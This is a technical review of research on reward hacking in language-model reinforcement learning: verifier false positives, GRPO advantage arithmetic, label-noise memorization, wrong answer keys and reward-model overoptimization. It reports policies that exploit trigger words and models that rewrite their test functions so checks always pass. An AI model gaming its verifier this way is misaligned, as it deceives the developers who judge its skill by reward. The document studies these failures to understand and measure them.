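# Whether policies learn genuine skill before exploiting verifier false positives

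## Background: a policy, a fallible verifier and two reward curves

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system makes attempts, gets a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards whatever earned higher rewards. When the system is a language model, an attempt is a response to a prompt, such as a worked arithmetic problem or a short program, and the model being trained is usually called the policy. Formally, a policy is a probability distribution that gives some probability to every possible response to a prompt, and running it draws one of them at random. The randomness matters because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, an agent that always makes the same choice may never find a better one.

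Language models mostly get their rewards from an automatic scorer, called the verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, groups verifiers into programs that compare the final answer with an answer key, test suites that run the submitted code, and second language models that act as judges. In older work, reward models, which are networks fitted to human preferences, do the same job.

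Verifiers make mistakes. The answers "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a checker that compares strings will reject one if the answer key has the other. Some language-model judges approve a response that consists of a single colon. A policy trained against a fallible verifier can increase its reward by getting better at the task or by producing more of what the verifier wrongly accepts, which is called exploitation (or reward hacking in many papers). Which happens first is an empirical question. There is some reason to expect skill to come first, since neural networks trained on partly wrong labels usually fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. Whether this carries over to reinforcement learning depends on how its updates work.

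### One training step

In each step, the policy samples several responses to every prompt in a batch, the verifier scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the policy's weights. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the adjustment into two factors: the direction that makes a given response more likely, and a number for how good the response was. A positive number makes the response more likely, and a negative number makes it less likely. Most current methods use the advantage as this number, which is how much better or worse than average the response did.

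Many of the experiments on this topic use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO takes the average over the responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

In this example, a policy gives four responses to one arithmetic problem. Response A is correct. B is wrong, but the verifier accepts it. C and D are wrong and earn nothing. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A and B each get a normalized reward of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. The table compares these results with those from a correct verifier.

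| Response | Reward, faulty verifier | Advantage | Reward, correct verifier | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B: wrong, accepted | 1 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C: wrong, rejected | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D: wrong, rejected | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The correct response and the false positive get the same push, and nothing in the formula can distinguish them. The error also lowers the correct response's advantage from 1.73 to 1.00, because being accepted is now less unusual in the group. If the verifier accepted C as well, the three accepted responses would get +0.58 each, and the two wrong ones among them would together receive twice the push of the right one. If it accepted all four, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that methods of this family fully trust the reward signal.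 Gupta and Joshi conclude that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

Pushes of equal size can still have different effects. When a trick works on every prompt, the whole batch pushes the policy towards it, whereas a correct solution to one problem helps with the next only as far as the method generalises.

### Four kinds of false positive

A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier rewards as correct, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. False negatives can slow training badly, but they don't reward the policy for being wrong, so whether a policy learns genuine skill before it exploits the verifier depends mainly on false positives. False positives differ in what a policy would have to do to produce another one.

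A policy cannot exploit random false positives. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error random if, given whether the response is correct, the error does not depend on the prompt or the wording. Suppose a verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers at random and never rejects a right one. A right answer then receives an average reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.2. In general the difference is $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, where $\rho^+$ is the false-positive rate among wrong responses and $\rho^-$ the false-negative rate among right ones. As long as this difference is positive, the reward favours right answers, though less strongly than a perfect verifier's would, and nothing else about a response raises its average reward.

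Other false positives are specific to one task. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies MBPP, a collection of short programming exercises with about three tests each. With so few tests, some wrong programs pass, and a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so these errors do not average out over training. The policy can earn reward repeatedly with a particular wrong program, but only on that exercise, and learning it does not help on the next one.

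A trigger is a property of the response, such as a word or a format, that makes the verifier accept it whether or not it is right. Triggers carry over between prompts more easily than task-bound errors do. Egashira and colleagues built verifiers that accept any response containing the word "python", or the word "Certainly", so a policy that learns to include the accepted word earns the reward on every prompt. They also built a verifier that accepts any numerical answer close enough to the true value. This case falls between a task-bound error and a trigger, because which answers pass depends on the problem, but a policy can still learn a general habit of getting roughly the right number.

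The remaining possibility is that the policy alters the verifier. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave models write access to the function that ran the tests on their code, so a model could replace the checks with ones that always passed. The tests may be sound until the policy changes them, so an audit before training would find nothing wrong. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put altering the verifier at the far end of a scale that starts with exploiting surface features such as length and flattery. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) draws a similar distinction between a flawed reward signal and an environment with too few constraints, but describes the boundary as fuzzy.

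The distinction is useful because two verifiers with the same error rate can have very different effects. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate.

### Why both curves are necessary

A training run automatically records the verifier reward, the average score the policy actually trains on. True reward is the average score a correct verifier would have given to the same responses. (Papers often call the verifier reward "proxy" reward and the true reward "gold" or "oracle" reward.) If rewards are either 0 or 1, and $R$ and $R^*$ stand for verifier and true reward, then

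$$R = (1 - \rho^-)\,R^* + \rho^+\,(1 - R^*)$$

Without false negatives, the gap $R - R^*$ is exactly the share of all responses that are false positives.

The same verifier reward curve can reflect different levels of skill. If reward climbs from 0.3 to 0.8 over a run, the policy may now solve 80% of the problems. It may also still solve only 30% and be rewarded for wrong answers on another 50%, or solve none and be rewarded only for wrong answers.

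True reward is also ambiguous on its own. If it stalls at 0.5, the remaining problems may be too hard for the model, in which case verifier reward should also stall near 0.5. If verifier reward is close to 1 instead, the more likely explanation is that nearly every response already receives reward, so the groups no longer produce any advantage to learn from. Determining whether the stall is a plateau (a level below what a correct verifier would have produced) requires a comparison run with a correct verifier.

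Developers with a correct verifier that was practical to run would train on it. Experimenters instead choose settings where they can hold a better scorer back from training. Egashira and colleagues use arithmetic, where a computer can check every answer. Zhang scores programs with a second suite of roughly a hundred tests per exercise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an earlier and influential paper by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, uses one fixed reward model in place of human annotators and trains the policy against another.

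### The possible orders

Skill and exploitation can arrive in several orders, and each leaves a different pattern on the two curves.

| Order | Verifier reward | True reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill first | Rises throughout | Rises alongside, then stalls or falls | Small at first, opens late |
| Both together | Rises quickly | Rises more slowly and levels off early | Opens from the start |
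| Exploit first | Rises quickly | Flat or falling from the start | Accounts for nearly all the gain |
| Exploit never | Rises | Rises in parallel | Absent, or present but not growing |

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, report a clear case of policies learning genuine skill before exploiting the verifier. They trained coding models against an incomplete test harness with known loopholes and used a complete harness only for measurement. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12. Judged by verifier reward alone, the run would have looked like a success. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the term overoptimization for this late stage, where further gains in verifier reward lower the true reward. A fall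 in true reward during training is also called collapse.

With the near-miss arithmetic verifier, the policy seems to have learned genuine skill and exploited false positives at the same time. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy produced. True reward still rose, since learning to get close to the right number is part of learning to get it right, but it settled below that of the clean run.

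One would expect the policy to learn the exploit first when honest attempts are rarely rewarded and the exploit is already common. If honest attempts succeed one time in five and the exploit always succeeds, the average reward is 0.2 for honest attempts and 1.0 for the exploit. Training still reinforces the successful honest attempts, but it also discourages the failed ones, which are four times as common. The policy may then stop making honest attempts before it has improved at them.

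A widening gap between the curves would be evidence against "exploit never", but a gap alone is not. Zhang found that the share of false positives in training was at its long-run level from the first steps, and that the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. The verifier gave the policy too much reward throughout, but the policy did not learn to increase the excess.

Some runs do not fit the table. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the models tried to rewrite the tests from the first step and mostly failed, went back to solving the problems honestly at around step 10, and returned to rewriting the tests from about step 25, this time successfully. The attempts to exploit therefore began before the honest period, but exploitation appears in the reward curves only after it, because a failed exploit earns no reward and leaves no gap between the curves. It is also unclear whether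 the models showed skill during the honest period, since their rate of correct solutions on these problems stayed low.

Whether skill or exploitation appears to come first can also depend on how onset is defined. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines it as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses exploit the verifier. This is a sensible measure of when exploitation has taken over, but a poor guide to when it began. An exploit that starts in 1% of responses and doubles every ten steps will not reach half until about step 56, despite growing from the first update. If true reward improved in the meantime, the run would count as skill first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this problem by requiring both a reward gap and visible shortcut behaviour, trying twelve pairs of thresholds,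 and reporting both the range of onsets and the most frequent one.

### Two differences from supervised learning

In supervised learning, a network trains on a fixed set of labeled examples, so the share of wrong labels stays constant throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own training data. *DeepSeekMath* notes that supervised fine-tuning uses examples that people selected, while GRPO uses outputs from the current policy. Each update therefore changes the next batch, and false positives that were rare at the start can come to make up most of what the verifier rewards. Egashira and colleagues found that training can collapse completely even when the initial false-positive rate is very low.

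The other difference helps the policy. A verifier can reward an exploit only after the policy has sampled it, whereas a supervised network trains on a wrong label even if it would never have produced that answer. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 responses per step for up to 500 steps, for a maximum of 128,000. At that rate, an exploit that appears in one response per thousand is sampled about once every four steps. One that appears once per million has roughly a 12% chance of being sampled over a full run if its frequency stays constant, though training on one behaviour can make related ones more likely. Still, when Egashira and colleagues used the "python" trigger on an instruction-tuned model that never produced the word, the model trained much as it would have with a correct verifier.

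## Learning from wrong labels: supervised networks and RL with wrong answer keys

The idea that a policy might learn the task before it learns the verifier's mistakes comes from image classification. In a typical experiment, researchers replace some of the training labels in a reliably labeled dataset with wrong ones, train a network on the result, and test it against correct labels. This setting is simpler than reinforcement learning (RL), and researchers understand fairly well why networks in it learn the task before they learn the wrong labels, and when they don't.

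### The order in image classification

Large networks can fit a training set even when every label is random. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, asked whether networks also learn real data by memorizing individual examples. They corrupted between 20% and 80% of the training data in MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). With random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network reached high accuracy on the training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels.

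They also estimated how complicated the network's decision rule was by counting the images whose predicted class could be altered by a tiny change to the pixels. This count rose sharply as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise. They concluded that networks learn simple, shared patterns first and memorize afterwards.

A peak in held-out accuracy is only indirect evidence, because it doesn't show how the network classifies the mislabelled images themselves. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. They then tracked whether its predictions on the mislabelled images matched the true class, the wrong label or neither. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images, even though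 it had only seen them with wrong labels, but later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) measured the timing more closely. They trained a small network on MNIST for 200 epochs (passes through the training set), with ten runs at each noise rate. The wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine digits.

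| Wrong labels | Mislabelled images predicted as their true class, epoch 5 | Epoch at which half of the wrong labels are memorized | Best test accuracy | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 18 | 97.3% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 20 | 96.5% | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 21 | 94.8% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 23 | 86.3% | 20.0% |

Test accuracy was highest between epochs 3 and 6, and memorization only began around epoch 10. By the end, the networks reproduced 96% to 98% of the wrong labels, and test accuracy had fallen to roughly the share of training labels that were correct.

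Most of the labels in the last row are wrong, but the true class is still the most common label for each digit at 20%, because the wrong labels are spread over the other nine classes at about 9% each.

### Why the correct labels win at first

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, explain the order by looking at the gradient of each training example, which is the change in the weights that the example calls for. With two classes, the gradient for an image $x$ with label $y$ (0 or 1) is

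$$\nabla \ell = (f(x) - y)\,\nabla h(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the predicted probability of class 1, $h(x)$ is the network's output before conversion to a probability, and $\nabla h(x)$ is the direction in weight space that raises this output fastest. The first factor is the prediction error, which depends on the label, while the second depends only on the image. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin prove that similar images have similar $\nabla h$ in very wide two-layer networks, and they observe the same in deeper networks.

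Two images of a seven, one labelled correctly and one labelled as a nine, push the weights in nearly opposite directions. Most sevens are labelled correctly, so the combined updates still move the weights in the right direction.

Suppose a two-class problem has 100 images of one class, 20 of which are mislabelled. For simplicity, suppose also that all 100 have exactly the same $\nabla h$. Before training, the network gives each image a probability of 0.5 of belonging to its true class. Each of the 80 correctly labelled images pushes this probability up with strength 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 40. Each of the 20 mislabelled images pushes it down with strength 0.5, for a total of 10. The net push is 30, compared with 50 if all the labels were correct. The network therefore takes a step in the same direction as with correct labels, but 0.6 times as long.

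The balance then changes as the network learns:

| Probability of the true class | Push from 80 correct labels | Push from 20 wrong labels | Net push | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +40 | −10 | +30 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | +32 | −12 | +20 | 2.7 |
| 0.7 | +24 | −14 | +10 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | +16 | −16 | 0 | 1.0 |

Correctly labelled images produce smaller gradients as the network's predictions approach their labels, while mislabelled images produce larger ones because the predictions move away from theirs. The two cancel when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.8. It then assigns all 100 images to their true class, including the 20 with wrong labels.

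Training would stop there if the images were identical. But real images differ, and each mislabelled one still has an error of 0.8, four times that of a correctly labelled one. Its gradient therefore changes how the network responds to whatever distinguishes that image from the rest. The correctly labelled images do little to cancel this change, so the network starts to memorize the wrong labels. Liu, Razavian and colleagues prove a version of this for a linear classifier with two clusters of data. At first the gradient points towards the boundary between the true classes, and later it turns towards directions unrelated to the classes. In high dimensions there are enough of these directions for the classifier to fit every wrong label.

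Measurements are consistent with this account. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin trained a network to distinguish images of sevens from nines with 40% of the labels wrong. At the start of training, the combined gradient of the correctly labelled images was about 1.5 times as large as that of the mislabelled ones, as expected from the 60:40 split. The ratio had fallen to about 1 by the time test error reached its minimum.

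If a share $\delta$ of the labels is wrong and the errors are spread evenly over $C$ classes, the initial ratio is approximately $(C-1)(1-\delta)/\delta$. With ten classes and 80% wrong labels, the ratio is about 2.25, which fits the finding that MNIST networks still learned the true classes first at that noise rate.

### Errors that networks learn early

The argument depends on wrong labels having little in common. If they share a pattern, their gradients add up, and the network can learn the pattern as quickly as it learns the task.

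Baygorrea and Gomes tested this with what they call pair-flip noise, in which every mislabelled digit gets the next digit as its label, so a mislabelled three is always labelled four. With 40% of the labels wrong, the network predicted the wrong label for 21.0% of the mislabelled images after one epoch. When the same number of wrong labels were spread across all nine other classes, the figure was 0.8%. The network had learned the general pattern that some threes count as fours, and it applied this to correctly and incorrectly labelled threes alike. It had not yet memorized which images had wrong labels, since a prediction that ignored whether an image was mislabelled would have matched the wrong label almost as often (19.4%). Memorization of individual labels again came later, from around epoch 11.

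When every training label was wrong but otherwise random, test accuracy fell to 0.5%, far below the 10% that guessing would give. The only pattern in those labels was that no image was labeled with its true class, and the network learned this well enough to avoid the true class on new images too.

Spurious features should have a similar effect. Suppose that the 20 mislabelled images in the example above all have the same small mark in one corner, and that no correctly labelled image has it. The mark gives these 20 images a direction in weight space that only they share. Nothing opposes their combined push of 10 along that direction, so from the first step the network can start learning to associate the mark with the wrong class. In RL, a trigger such as the word "python" in one of Egashira and colleagues' verifiers plays the same role as the mark.

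The order can also fail because the task is hard to learn. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic tasks memorized wrong labels faster than correct ones. The gap appeared with three different optimizers and was larger when there were fewer wrong labels. In these tasks, networks reach 100% accuracy on the training set long before they do well on new problems, a delay that researchers call grokking. The gradient account explains part of this. If the network cannot yet pick up the rule that connects the correct examples, their gradients have no shared direction to dominate the early updates. But this doesn't explain why networks memorize the wrong labels faster.

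Networks first learn whatever pattern is easy to represent and shared by many examples. In image classification with random errors, that pattern happens to be the one in the correct labels, but "correct labels first" is too broad as a general rule.

### Stopping before memorization

If test accuracy peaks before memorization begins, an obvious remedy is to stop training at the peak. The difficulty is finding it without correct labels. Training loss is a poor guide, because it keeps falling while the network memorizes. Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules by how much test accuracy each one lost relative to the best epoch:

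| Stopping rule | Loss at 40% wrong labels | Loss at 80% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Train to the end | 30.8 points | 66.3 points |
| Stop when training loss levels off | 28.9 | 65.1 |
| Best accuracy on 500 held-out images with equally noisy labels | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Label Wave, best setting | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The held-out set works even though its labels are as noisy as the training labels. Its errors are drawn independently, so memorizing the training errors doesn't help a network predict them. Label Wave needs no held-out data. It counts the training images whose predicted class changes from one epoch to the next, and stops training when this count reaches its first minimum, just before memorization starts to change predictions again.

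A stopping rule that works at one noise rate may fail at another. Baygorrea and Gomes had hoped to stop training at the peak of a statistic that combines the uncertainty and unevenness of the network's predictions. Stopping there lost 0.4 points with 40% wrong labels but 31.0 points with 60%, because the peak had moved into the memorization phase.

Another option is to keep training but keep the network close to what it learned early on. Liu, Razavian and colleagues keep a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and add a loss term that rewards agreement with it. For many mislabelled images, this average favours the true class, because the network predicted that class before it began to memorize the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels, the method reached a test accuracy of 89.15%, compared with 81.88% in an earlier study they cite that trained the same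 kind of network in the ordinary way.

### Wrong answer keys in reinforcement learning

The closest equivalent in RL is a prompt with a wrong answer key. Although the verifier compares each response with the key correctly, it rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong answer.

A wrong answer key, like any other false positive, yields reward only if the policy produces that wrong answer. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, the answer key lists 17, and the policy gives eight responses. If none is 17, all eight get a reward of 0, every GRPO advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. If exactly one is 17, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The response with 17 gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each, including any that answered 12.

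How often this happens depends on how often the policy answers 17. If 1% of its responses give that answer, about 8% of groups of eight will contain it, compared with about 94% if 30% of its responses do.

In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call a wrong answer key active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it can't. Formally, a key is active if the policy gives it a probability above zero. Taken literally, this would make almost every key active, since language models give nearly any string some tiny probability. In practice, the distinction depends on whether the wrong answer appears among the sampled responses.

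They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with four billion parameters, on 800 maths problems. The inactive keys were strings the model was very unlikely to write, and the active keys were wrong answers it gave during training. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, where the model scored 24.8% before this training.

| Wrong keys | Inactive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
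| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

With 90% of the keys wrong but inactive, the policy still improved by more than 11 points, even though only 80 problems had a correct key. The other 720 mostly wasted computation. With 90% wrong and active, it ended up worse than before training. The gap between inactive and active wrong keys is 6.3 points at 10% but only 0.6 at 50%, which looks more like variation between runs than a real trend. The 50% results also suggest that much of the harm from wrong keys can come from right answers going unrewarded. Wrong keys are therefore an imperfect test of exploitation, which depends on wrong answers being rewarded.

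### Accuracy on prompts with wrong keys

Testing whether the supervised order carries over to RL requires tracking the policy's answers on mislabelled prompts. Yang and colleagues did this with half of the keys wrong, taking the most common answer among a prompt's responses as the policy's answer. At first, accuracy rose similarly on prompts with correct and wrong keys, passing 60% on both. It then kept improving on the prompts with correct keys but lagged on the others. They call the first phase "early correctness coherence". It resembles the result of Liu, Razavian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, where the network also gave correct answers on examples whose training labels were wrong.

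The explanation is similar too. All problems share the same weights, so an update that helps the policy solve a problem with a correct key also tends to help on a problem with a wrong one. Yang and colleagues derive a condition for this effect to win:

$$\gamma\,(1-\rho)\,G_c > \rho\,G_n$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of wrong keys, $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average advantage sizes on prompts with correct and wrong keys, and $\gamma$ measures how well learning transfers from one problem to another. If $G_c = G_n$ and transfer is perfect ($\gamma = 1$), training favors right answers as long as fewer than half of the keys are wrong, as in the two-class image example. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the limit falls to one third.

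The derivation also assumes that the policy starts out more likely to give the right answer than the wrong answer in the key. This is a substantial assumption, because it can fail when the key's wrong answer is the policy's most common mistake.

GRPO's formula suggests why the prompts with wrong keys fall behind later. Once all eight responses to a prompt with a correct key are right, their advantages are zero and the prompt stops contributing. But if a prompt has a wrong key, and the policy gives the right answer seven times and the key's answer once, the policy gets the large push towards the wrong answer calculated above. As in the supervised case, the correct examples lose influence because the model has learned them.

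But in RL, unlike in supervised learning, a wrong answer key stops affecting training if the policy becomes so reliable that it no longer produces the key's answer. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the policy improves compared with how quickly the wrong answer becomes more common.

Some of the early improvement on mislabelled prompts may come from learning the answer format rather than from genuine skill. Untrained base models often lose points because they don't put their answers in the expected form, and training with almost any reward can fix that.

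Yang and colleagues use the early phase to repair the keys. After a few epochs, they replace a key with the policy's most common answer if that answer has been growing more frequent and has stayed the same over time. With 50% active wrong keys, this raised average accuracy from 35.5% to 41.9%. A standard remedy from supervised learning is to train only on examples with a small loss, because those are more likely to have correct labels, but here it lowered accuracy to 18.1%. In RL, a small loss often means that the responses to a prompt were all correct or all incorrect, so the prompt offered little to learn.

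### How much harm wrong keys do

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that many of the "incorrect" keys in a dataset used by Shao and colleagues were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form. The Shao study was one of several from 2025 suggesting that wrong keys hardly matter. It reported that a model trained entirely on incorrect answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. Using GPT-5 Pro, a second model as a judge and manual checks, Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems whose keys were actually wrong.

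They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems with GRPO. Accuracy was 9.0% lower than with correct keys on MATH-500, 10.0% lower on AIME and 8.5% lower on AMC (the last two are mathematics competitions). The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box, so any gain over the untrained model may well have come from formatting. Lower noise rates did less damage, but it was still measurable, starting at 1.5% when one key in ten was wrong.

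The wrong keys in this dataset came from the model's own earlier mistakes, which makes them about as easy for the policy to match as wrong keys can be. Average training reward was 149% higher with them than with correct keys. The policy already favoured many of these answers, so it could earn reward without learning anything new. Because every key was wrong, the experiment can't show whether the policy would otherwise have learned the skill first, but it does show that some false positives are much easier to reach than right answers.

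Keys chosen at random did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7% to 27.8% below where it started. This is surprising, because a random number should usually be an inactive key. The reason may be that no correct keys were left to supply a useful signal, so the only rewards came from lucky matches. A single match in a group gets a very large advantage, which would be +3.87 with Zhu and Kang's groups of 16. Training would then mostly reinforce guesses.

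Errors made by people also seem harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected 372. Across five models, training on the original version gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected one.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, got better results for some models. They replaced 0% to 90% of the answer keys with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on maths and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong, but Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. For Llama on maths, training reward rose almost identically however many keys were wrong, which suggests that the model fitted wrong answers about as easily as right ones.

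Part of the disagreement is about what counts as robust. Rahman and colleagues ask whether a model still improves, while Zhu and Kang ask how far it falls short of a model trained on correct keys. A Qwen model trained on wrong keys can improve a lot and still score several points lower than it would have with correct ones. Contamination of the kind Zhu and Kang found would also make the Qwen result look better than it is, since these wrong keys again come from the model's own answers.

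The difference between Qwen and Llama is harder to dismiss, and it seems to come from what the models learned before RL. In a separate experiment with only eight maths problems and correct answer keys, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached its maximum training reward by step 55, having gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7 points. Llama's reasoning also supported its final answer less often, even when the answer was right, as one would expect from a model that memorizes answers.

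Rahman and colleagues then trained the Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this preparation, the model improved during RL even with 70% of the answer keys wrong. The preparation may have increased $\gamma$ in Yang and colleagues' condition, so that a solution to one problem helped more with the next.

All of these experiments fix the share of wrong keys in advance. The share can change during training when the policy supplies its own keys, for example by treating the most common answer among its responses as correct. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that performance in this setting improves at first and then deteriorates rapidly. The keys were already becoming less accurate before the collapse, because each round of training on wrong majority answers made such answers more common in the next. When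 the experimenters masked the wrong keys and trained only on the rest, performance stayed stable.

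## Learned reward models: true reward rises, then falls

Much of the evidence that policies improve before they exploit errors comes from learned reward models. Unlike the errors in an answer key, a reward model's errors can turn up in any response to any prompt, and nobody has a list of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's score almost always rises during a run, while quality as people would judge it rises only for a while and then often falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve a year earlier in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and much of the later work copies their set-up.

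### A reward model in place of human judges

To avoid the cost of human ratings, Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then used one of these smaller models as the verifier and the gold model only to measure the result.

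They optimized against the verifier with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the RL method from which GRPO derives, and separately with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a policy with fixed weights and keeps the one with the highest verifier reward.

One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 responses, the answer with the highest verifier reward (0.23) was a sponge, which had a true reward of 0.48. Among 100 responses, the answer with the highest verifier reward (0.90) was a tornado, which had a true reward of −0.34.

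### Distance from the starting policy

To put runs on a common scale, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized policy had moved from the one it started as. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{init}}(y)$ are the probabilities that the optimized and starting policies assign to a response $y$, and the average is over responses from the optimized policy. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical. If the optimized policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave once in a thousand times, the divergence is $\log 1000 \approx 6.9$. For best-of-n, it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000.

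The curves use the square root of this quantity, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its root behaves more like an ordinary distance. In the RL runs, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

Within one RL run, $d$ can therefore be used to track the progress of optimization. It is a poor way to compare methods, though, because RL needed a much larger $d$ than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that some policy changes increase the divergence without affecting either reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably.

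### Two formulas and their peaks

With the starting policy's true reward set to zero, these formulas fitted the measurements well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast true reward rises, and $b$ sets how fast the gains shrink with distance.

True reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at $d = a/(2b)$, and its height is $a^2/(4b)$. For RL the slope is $a - b\log d - b$. Setting it to zero gives $\log d = a/b - 1$, so the peak is at $d = \exp(a/b - 1)$, with a height of $b\exp(a/b - 1)$.

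The paper plots its values of $a$ and $b$ but doesn't list them, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2.5$, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 and corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 responses. True reward is 0.625 standard deviations of the gold model's scores at the peak and falls back to zero at $d = 5$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, RL peaks at $d = \exp(1.5) \approx 4.5$ with a true reward of 0.90, which falls back to zero at $d \approx 12.2$.

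Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The RL formula is less certain. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right for the beginning of training, when one would want to know whether exploitation has already started. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the RL formula to methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It fitted those runs too, but a quadratic in $d$ (the best-of-n shape) fitted about as well.

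### What moves the peak

Larger reward models let true reward rise further. In RL, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for every reward-model size, while $b$ fell smoothly as size increased. Because $b$ sits inside the exponential, a modest reduction moves the peak a long way, as these illustrative values with $a = 0.5$ show:

| $b$ | Distance at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | True reward at the peak |
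|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 0.68 |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.90 |
| 0.15 | 10.3 | 106 | 1.55 |

More comparisons also led to a higher true reward and less overoptimization, once there were at least about 2,000. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Going through the same comparisons four times brought no improvement.

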